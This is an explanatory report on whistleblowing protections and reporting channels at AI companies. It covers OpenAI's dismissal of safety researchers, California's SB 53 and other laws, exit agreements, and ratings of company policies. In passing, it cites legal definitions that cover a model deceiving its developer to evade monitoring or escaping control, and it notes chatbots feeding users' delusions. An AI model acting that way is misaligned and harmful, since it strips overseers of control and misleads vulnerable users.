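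OpenAI called in other people besides the three, so there is a comparison group. The public doesn't know what investigators found on anyone else's phone, or what happened to any employee who sent similar messages but had criticised nobody. The comparison would also have to cover all of OpenAI's complaints about the three, since it says Signal was only part of the reason.

**Written reasons.** Giving written reasons at the time of a dismissal makes it harder for a company to change its explanation later. The three say they received none. OpenAI has publicly cited mishandled information, then a pattern of misconduct, then a further breach of trust. These descriptions are compatible, but they are so broad that almost any later explanation would fit them.

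Companies have reason to write little down, since anything specific can appear in a lawsuit. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned to avoid specifics after Aschenbrenner's precise account of what it told him made the company look worse. Girish Sastry, another former employee, is less charitable, saying that OpenAI gives vague reasons and expects people to forget.

**Clarity of the rule beforehand.** OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter replies that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing policies for it as the work went on. Both could be right, because some rules may have been clearer than others. Any OpenAI researcher would know not to send the design of a new model to an outsider. A ban on Signal might be less obvious to someone whose job was to build trust with outside investigators. The reason Balesni reports, "speaking too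 much" to safety organisations, isn't a rule an employee could follow, because nobody can tell in advance how much is too much. OpenAI's public statements do not quote the rules that the three allegedly broke.

OpenAI's own security team ran the inquiry, not an independent investigator. The inquiry may have been thorough, as the company says, but the team was looking for a leak and had little reason to ask whether executives wanted to get rid of a critic. It is also unclear who approved the dismissals, and whether that person had opposed Korbak over METR's access or Balesni over his proposal. An outside lawyer could have checked both. Google investigated Gebru's departure internally and then changed its procedures for sensitive exits, but it did not publish its findings, so outsiders could not use them to settle the dispute.

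If the researchers' account is accurate, the October case therefore fails the test of written reasons. The inquiry was also not independent, and the timing reveals little. The other two tests are the most likely to show whether the same conduct would have led OpenAI to dismiss an employee who had not dissented, but they depend on records that only OpenAI holds.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence others

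Colleagues usually know that someone objected and is now gone, but they don't see the evidence behind the dismissal, so even a well-founded one can look like retaliation. After Gebru left Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company. He did not concede that Google had treated her unlawfully or that its account of her departure was wrong.

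An employee may also stay silent even if she thinks the company was probably right. The engineer in the earlier worked example expected a gain of 2 units from speaking up. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the three researchers deserved dismissal and a 30% chance that OpenAI punished them for their concerns. She puts her own risk of being dismissed for speaking up at 10% if OpenAI did punish them and at zero otherwise, and she counts dismissal as a loss of 100 units. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which exceeds her expected gain, so she stays silent. If better information lowered the 30% to 10%, her expected loss would fall to 1 and she would speak up.

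Unclear rules can silence even people who don't suspect retaliation. If everyone at OpenAI accepted that the three had mishandled information, a colleague who had to answer METR's questions next week would still need to know what they did wrong to avoid repeating it. Without that knowledge, her safest choice would be to say as little as possible, even about subjects the company wants her to discuss. Secrecy about the offence can therefore discourage legitimate contact more than a harsh but specific rule would.

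Statements of support do little to correct this. thezvi observes that OpenAI would have endorsed open debate whether or not it was sincere, so the endorsement gives staff little information. Employees would learn more if the company promoted someone who had publicly disagreed with it, or changed a launch because of her objection and told everyone why.

### What a company could disclose

Employers have a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, and OpenAI says it generally does so. But it could publish several things without describing any individual's conduct:

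- The text of the rules on outside contact and messaging apps, with the date each took effect.
- The kind of breach involved, such as sending secrets to an outsider or using an unapproved app, without the content.
- The number of employees investigated for similar breaches over several years, and how many received a warning or lost their jobs.
- Whether anyone involved in the decision had been in a dispute with the people dismissed.
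- Whether someone outside management reviewed the evidence, and what that person concluded about retaliation.

Disciplinary figures can identify people when the numbers are small. If OpenAI reported that four employees broke a rule and three lost their jobs, colleagues might guess who the fourth was. Combining figures from several years or for several types of breach would make guessing harder. The company could also let an outside reviewer see the individual files and publish only whether the company had treated similar cases alike.

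Privacy is a weaker objection to explaining a dismissal when the dismissed employees want the reasons. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. The company could send each of them a written account and let them publish it, after removing trade secrets and details about other people. The account could be used against OpenAI in court, and the researchers could publish only the parts that helped them, unless they agreed beforehand to publish all of it or nothing.

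Publishing the rules on outside contact would raise none of these difficulties. An OpenAI engineer could check what she may tell an evaluator, and which app she may use to do so, without knowing why her colleagues lost their jobs.

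## Where internal reporting ends and legal whistleblowing begins

A company's rules on outside contact determine whom an engineer can talk to without breaching her contract. Whether the company may lawfully punish her for talking is a separate question that depends on whom she tells, what she reports and where she works. She can therefore lose legal protection by taking a sound concern to the wrong person.

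| | Internal escalation | External whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears | Managers, compliance staff, officers or directors | A regulator, prosecutor, legislator or journalist |
| What she may disclose | Confidential details, to colleagues with permission to see them | What an authority needs to investigate a suspected breach of law, but much less to the press |
| What she must show | Good faith under most company policies, and a reasonable belief under most statutes | A reasonable belief, usually that someone broke the law |
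| What protects her | Company policy, and in some places a statute | A statute, if she goes to a recipient it names |
| What remedy follows | The company can fix the problem or undo a penalty | An authority can investigate and fine, and a court can award damages or her old job |

Courts can also help someone who reported only internally, but only where the law covers internal reports.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to reporting than many employees may assume. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exemption does not cover disclosures to journalists or nonprofit evaluators. It also may not protect an engineer who reports a danger she thinks is legal.

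### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.

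A tester who checks whether a model can help build biological weapons clearly qualifies for whistleblower protection under California's AI law. An engineer who maintains the training software and happens to notice a falsified result may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people protected. An earlier version of the bill had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the law but praises it for protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights.

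A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the part of SB 53 that governs safety and transparency.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so an employee worried about the military's lawful use of a model could not rely on it.

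The second ground also covers breaches of a large developer's own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. A noncompliance report can therefore also be a legal whistleblowing report. At Anthropic, this applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework. Failing to follow the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy violates SB 53 only if it also breaches a legal duty, for example by making one of the company's public statements about catastrophic risk materially false.

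### Internal reports under SB 53

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Inside the company, it protects her if she tells someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. It does not protect her if she tells only a colleague who has neither kind of authority.

The Act may not protect reports to compliance staff. A compliance officer has authority to investigate, but he isn't a covered employee unless he is also responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A court might still protect a report to him, because the Act directs courts to interpret it liberally. Until a court rules on this, an engineer can avoid the problem by sending the same report to her manager.

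Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees. The law sets these requirements:

1. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information shows a danger or violation of the kinds SB 53 covers.
2. The company must update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
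3. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If she accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

The monthly and quarterly updates fill two gaps in OpenAI's published policy. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and even the first monthly update could arrive after a launch.

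An employee can use the reporting channel if she sincerely believes there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who carelessly but honestly misread a test could file a report and have no claim under the law if her manager punished her for it.

### Employees outside SB 53's definition

Most other employees in California have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which Smith (2026) says covers almost every employer in the state. It protects people who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53 preserves this protection for staff who are not covered employees. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects an employee even if the person she told already knew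 about the violation.

The table applies both laws to concerns that someone raises with her own manager:

| Concern | Safety tester | Engineer with no safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its legally required framework promises | SB 53 and section 1102.5 both apply | Section 1102.5 applies |
| The company followed every rule, but the model could help someone release a deadly virus | SB 53 applies if the danger is specific and substantial | Probably no protection |
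| The company followed every rule, but its chatbot feeds the delusions of vulnerable users | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |

The last row describes a real concern. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites chatbots that encourage users' delusions as an example of why AI needs better oversight. Such harm could affect thousands of people and still fall outside SB 53, because it builds up over many separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

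Section 1102.5 carries a civil penalty of $10,000 as well as damages, and successful plaintiffs can recover their lawyers' fees, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* says employees have a year from the retaliation to complain to that office unless a particular law provides otherwise.

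SB 53 also allows successful plaintiffs to recover fees. Its penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of the safety and transparency rules, not to retaliation. The most useful remedy for an employee who objects may be an early court order. According to the text on FindLaw, a judge considering a temporary order must take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not by itself suspend the order, but the company can still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

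### What an employee has to prove

US courts have often judged retaliation claims by a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case. The employee presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee then has to prove that this reason is a pretext. The last step is hard when the company holds most of the evidence.

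California uses a test that is easier for employees. Wallen Lawson, a sales manager at the paint company PPG, made two anonymous reports to its ethics hotline. He said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colour so that a retailer would have to sell it at a discount. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. In January 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled in his case that an employee only has to show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. SB 53 uses the same test.

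Courts don't assign percentages, but a simplified example shows how much this standard matters. Suppose the evidence suggests a 55% chance that an engineer's objection contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for mishandling a file. She meets her burden because 55% is more likely than not. The company doesn't meet its burden because 60% is well short of clear and convincing, so she wins. If the company only had to show that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway, it would win.

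The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, sets similar burdens of proof. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under the act need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Such an employee could therefore win even if her manager sincerely came to think less of her because she challenged him, which Burris's research suggests can happen.

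The employee still has to connect her report with the decision, which is harder if she made it anonymously. Statistics alone may not be enough to show that connection. In the earlier promotion example, retaliation explained 23% of the objectors' rejections, so each rejected objector would need evidence about her own case.

### Federal law and the employee who only reported internally

Employees who report concerns only internally can lack legal protection against retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected breaches of securities law before the company dismissed him. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not cover him because it protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

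Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports of shareholder fraud and certain other frauds. But it applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities and to their contractors. Employees also have only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, a deadline Somers missed. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay instead of ordinary back pay and gives employees at least six years to sue.

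Suppose an engineer finds that her company told investors it had completed a safety test when it hadn't. At Microsoft or Alphabet, Sarbanes-Oxley could protect her as soon as she told her manager. At a privately held developer, she would often have no federal protection for that conversation, though California law might cover it. Dodd-Frank would protect her once she reported the matter to the SEC in writing, but not from being fired before then.

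The ruling makes it risky to try internal channels first, as most insiders who win SEC awards seem to do. It also does not help an engineer whose concern is unrelated to securities law, since the SEC does not regulate model safety.

### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to reports of infringements of that Act.

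The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it, but their motives don't matter. They can report internally or go straight to an authority. Employers with 50 or more workers must generally acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Each country decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

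The burden of proof also favours the employee. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

| Law | What the employee must show | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Her report probably contributed to the penalty | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway |
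| Sarbanes-Oxley | The same | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | She reported and then suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds |

EU law does not generally protect people who warn about dangers that break no law, but the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect some dangers. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer who thinks the tests were too weak could therefore argue that the company broke this duty. She would still need reasonable grounds for thinking so, and the company could reply that it had simply made a difficult judgement.

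The directive works through national laws. An employee in Dublin or Paris can usually rely on them, but a colleague in San Francisco who raises the same concern about the same model probably can't.

### New York's RAISE Act and Labor Law

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's, but the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The RAISE Act imposes new duties on developers, which expands the range of conduct these workers can report under that protection.

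New York's Labor Law also covers conduct that an employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. An engineer there who has no safety duties could therefore be protected if she warned her supervisor about a lawful but dangerous launch, while an engineer in the same position in California probably would not be.

New York law normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to alert her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Dodd-Frank protects her only once she has gone to the SEC. Someone worried about both public safety and misleading statements to investors might need to alert the company and the SEC on the same day to be protected by both laws.

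### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered a bill that would remove many of these differences. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In late September 2026 the bill's main sponsor, Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

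The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an AI violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, so it would cover some dangers that no other law prohibits. It would protect reports to an employee's own superiors as well as to the government, according to Legisletter, so an employee who told only her manager would avoid the problem Somers faced. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

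Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from talking to Congress and federal agencies. It reports that 22 groups signed a letter supporting the bill.

Some supporters of the bill also want changes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, conclude that the bill meets most of the requirements of a strong law but could fail to protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. This would be a large gap, because the main US frontier safety laws are currently state laws. They also warn that the bill could fail to cover evaluators whom companies contract to test frontier models. It covers independent contractors, but an evaluator employed by an outside organisation may not have her own contract with the developer.

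A separate package in the House of Representatives could change the law more. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Its sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear whether this would displace SB 53's protections for employees, which are in California's Labor Code. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

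*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The letter put political pressure on the company but gave its employees no enforceable right.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements limited criticism

The current debate about whistleblowing in AI largely grew out of a contract dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI became more powerful. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he refused, although this put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk.

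Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff could lose theirs if they did not sign an exit agreement within 60 days, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the share sales that let them turn their equity into cash. A former employee could therefore have a legal right to criticise the company but be unable to afford to use it.

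Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave the company the power to cancel equity. The signature doesn't prove he had read or remembered that clause, and Vox's evidence doesn't contradict his statement that the company never used it.

Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the terms from its standard exit documents. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained such terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

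The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI, accusing it of making staff give up federal whistleblower payments and get its permission before disclosing information to regulators. SEC rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the agency about possible breaches of securities law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. It is unclear whether the SEC took any action.

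SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the reports it protects. This would not have helped Kokotajlo speak to the press, because SB 53 does not list journalists as recipients of protected reports.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

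1. **No gags.** Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. **Anonymous reporting.** Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. **Open criticism.** Companies should let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
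4. **Disclosure as a last resort.** Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle drew the strongest objections. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later led its Mission Alignment team, accepted the case for some whistleblower protection but warned that releasing confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous. He thought the letter would in effect let safety staff decide for themselves what to reveal. An employee who misjudged a technical document could give dangerous information to criminals or foreign governments, and fear of leaks could make executives more guarded with their safety teams.

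The letter said that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. But it didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company could review a concern for years and claim that the process was still working, or an employee could declare it a failure after a week.

The EU directive addresses this problem with deadlines. An employee may generally go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and has seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would not deal with the problem properly. Three months is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks, but both sides know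 how long she has to wait.

OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was essential and pointing to its internal Integrity Line, which met only part of the second principle. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. It also protects disclosures to the authorities, but not to the independent expert organisation that the letter proposed.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

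Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, raised a single concern through almost every kind of channel. In late 2023 he was testing the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, in his spare time. He believed he had found a way around the model's safeguards against harmful images.

| When | What Jones did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Reported the flaw inside Microsoft | Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, he said |
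| December 2023 | Reported it to OpenAI, then posted an open letter to its board on LinkedIn | Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the post, he said, and he did |
| January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass their safety systems |
| March 2024 | Wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers | The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but did not comment further |

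By March, his complaints went beyond the original flaw. He said the tool could produce sexualised images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, sometimes in answer to harmless requests. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw it until the company added better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for all ages.

Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns. It said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones so that it could test his claims, and had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI. This suggests that people at the company listened to him, but not that they fixed what he reported. Within days of CNBC publishing his complaint, the tool was blocking some of the requests he had highlighted. The publicity may have influenced Microsoft more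 than his earlier reports did, though engineers could already have been working on the change.

Jones wrote to the FTC about the age rating and marketing as well as the images. The rating and marketing gave the agency a possible reason to act, because it can pursue companies for deceiving consumers but has no general power to decide whether an AI model is safe enough. Employees who want a regulator to act on a danger that breaks no law may likewise need to find a false public statement connected with it.

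His legal position was weak at nearly every step. The law that empowers the FTC does not generally protect people who report to the agency. Washington State's courts allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy, but there is no public sign that Microsoft dismissed him, and such a claim would have been little use against a lesser penalty such as exclusion from meetings. SB 53 would not have protected him even if it had existed at the time, because he worked outside California and harmful images do not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. The federal bill might cover a similar employee, but that employee would have to persuade a court that the images posed a substantial danger to public safety.

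## Evidence on whether the channels work

Shane Jones got meetings with product leaders after he complained to Microsoft, but outsiders can't tell whether other employees who complain get the same response. The text of a company's policy shows only what the company promises. Figures on use show how many people report concerns and by which route, and figures on outcomes show what happened to the concern and to the person who raised it. A company could have an excellent policy that nobody uses, or a hotline that receives many reports but leads to no changes. Published ratings of AI companies deal almost entirely with policy text, while the best data on use and outcomes come from other industries.

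### Scoring the written policies

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared whistleblowing policies at seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. It gave each company up to 10 points on each of 29 items in five groups, averaged the items within each group, and then averaged the groups. It also scored ISO 37002, an international guideline on whistleblowing systems, as a "gold standard".

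| Group of items | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind | ISO 37002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Protection from retaliation | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Investigations | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Checks on the system itself | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| AI safety provisions | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | – |
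| Overall | 3.56 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 1.54 | 8.35 |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI scored 0 overall. None of the seven companies scored points for an appeal process, feedback within three months, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation.

The ranking depends heavily on the group of AI safety provisions, such as protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. ISO 37002 has no score for that group, so its 8.35 is the average of its scores on the other four groups. On those four alone, OpenAI would score 3.4, Meta 3.1, Anthropic 1.9, Google DeepMind 1.8 and xAI 1.4. Anthropic and Meta would no longer tie, and xAI would fall behind Google DeepMind.

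A score of 0 can mean that a company lacks a protection or that it hasn't published one. Google DeepMind scored 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. In a late 2025 survey, it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy promised an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. It also said people could go to regulators or other outsiders if it missed those deadlines. OpenAI and xAI answered that their policies had no specific timelines. By its own account, Google DeepMind had the strictest deadlines of the five US companies, although it scored lowest. Outsiders can't check this account because the company's detailed policies are internal.

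The July 2025 scores are also out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have since published new policies. Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy accessible, but published part of it that December. OpenAI's score of 3.56 was for its 2024 policy. The January 2026 revision added response times for misconduct reports, so OpenAI would probably now score better on investigations.

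The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, covers nine companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. These scores grade each company's safety practices as a whole and are not updates of the whistleblowing scores, so Anthropic's rise from 2.44 to 2.66 does not show whether its reporting channels improved. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the same index found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Weaker commitments can leave employees with fewer breaches to report, even if the reporting policy stays the same.

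### Why OpenAI scored 25% for speak-up culture

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies and reached a very different ranking. On speak-up culture, Stelling and colleagues gave 90% to Anthropic and to G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Microsoft and xAI got 75%, OpenAI got 25%, and most of the others got 10% or less. OpenAI lost points because its Preparedness Framework mentions a whistleblowing policy without promising that the company won't retaliate.

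OpenAI promises protection from retaliation in its Raising Concerns Policy, which also offers an anonymous line. But the researchers scored only the companies' frameworks, so they did not count that separate policy. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. The 65-point gap between the two ratings therefore mostly reflects where each company put its promises. An OpenAI employee who read only the rating might wrongly conclude that the company allows retaliation.

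SaferAI had reasons for its method. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so a rating that counted every document could favour those that publish the most. A promise in a framework may also carry more legal weight, since California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it must publish by law. However, this second reason doesn't explain Anthropic's high score, because the researchers rated its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not its legal compliance framework.

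High scores also warrant caution. xAI earned its 75% partly by promising to protect employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, it reported that its policy named none of seven listed forms of retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion from meetings. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The researchers acknowledge that a company can score well on detailed commitments and then fail to keep them.

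### The campaign for publication

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to make AI companies publish their policies, and more than 35 people and groups had signed its call by that December. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0.** The company discloses that it has a policy, gives contact details and makes a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1.** It publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work and when people get an answer.
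- **Level 2.** It publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as case numbers, outcomes and retaliation complaints.

AIWI's table puts OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at Level 0. No company has reached Level 2. The table still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, although after Anthropic's release in December, AIWI counted only four of the six companies as having no published policy. Anthropic could reasonably be classified either way because its release was partial.

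AIWI argues that companies risk little by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro all publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. This weakens any claim that such disclosure is impractical, though a bank with tens of thousands of staff can publish figures with less risk of exposing someone than a smaller company can.

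Publication may help employees as well as outsiders. In AIWI's interviews with current and former staff and contractors, many didn't know about their company's system or didn't understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the replies show real obstacles but not how common they are.

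### Benchmarks from corporate hotlines

The largest body of data on the use of reporting channels comes from NAVEX, the firm that supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Those organisations employ about 77 million people.

| Measure | Figure for 2025 |
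|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees, median organisation | 1.65 |
| The same, where organisations track only telephone and web reports | 1.06 |
| The same, where they track every source, including emails and conversations | 2.36 |
| Share of reports that investigators substantiated | 44% |
| Share of retaliation reports that they substantiated | 16% |
| Median time to close a case | 28 days, up from 21 in 2024 |
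| Median time to close a retaliation case | 35 days, up from 32 in 2024 |

A second hotline provider, Safecall (2026), reports that 56% of all its cases were anonymous. Only about 12% of people who approached England's NHS guardians did so anonymously, which suggests that the type of channel strongly affects the anonymous share. A high share on a web form doesn't necessarily mean that staff are unusually afraid.

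At the median rate of 1.65, Anthropic would receive about 92 reports a year and OpenAI about 173, based on LinkedIn's headcounts from July 2026. If the companies counted only telephone and web reports, the figures would be about 59 and 111. Few would concern dangerous models. Almost half of the reports in NAVEX's data are about workplace conduct, such as harassment or incivility, and NAVEX has no category for AI safety. An AI company could therefore receive 100 reports a year without receiving any about doubts over a launch.

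The benchmark also leaves out organisations with fewer than 10 reports. A company with 500 employees, for example, is included only if it received at least two reports per 100 staff. Excluding small companies with few reports probably raises the median, so a small AI company with fewer than 1.65 reports per 100 staff may be more typical than it looks.

Substantiation rates are hard to interpret because the company usually decides whether a report about itself is true. A rate of 44% means that its investigators upheld that share of reports. The 16% rate for retaliation could mean that most complainants were mistaken, that retaliation is hard to prove or that investigators favoured managers. According to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, the median share of reports alleging retaliation rose from 2.43% in 2021 to 3.08% in 2024.

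### Few problems or much fear

The number of reports depends on how many problems exist, how many of them people notice, and how often people report what they notice. Suppose staff at one company notice 100 problems and report 10% of them, while staff at another notice 20 and report half. Both companies receive 10 reports. If the first company then persuades its staff to report 20%, its count rises to 20 and it looks worse, although it now knows of twice as many problems. Report counts were ambiguous in the same way in Edmondson's study of hospital units.

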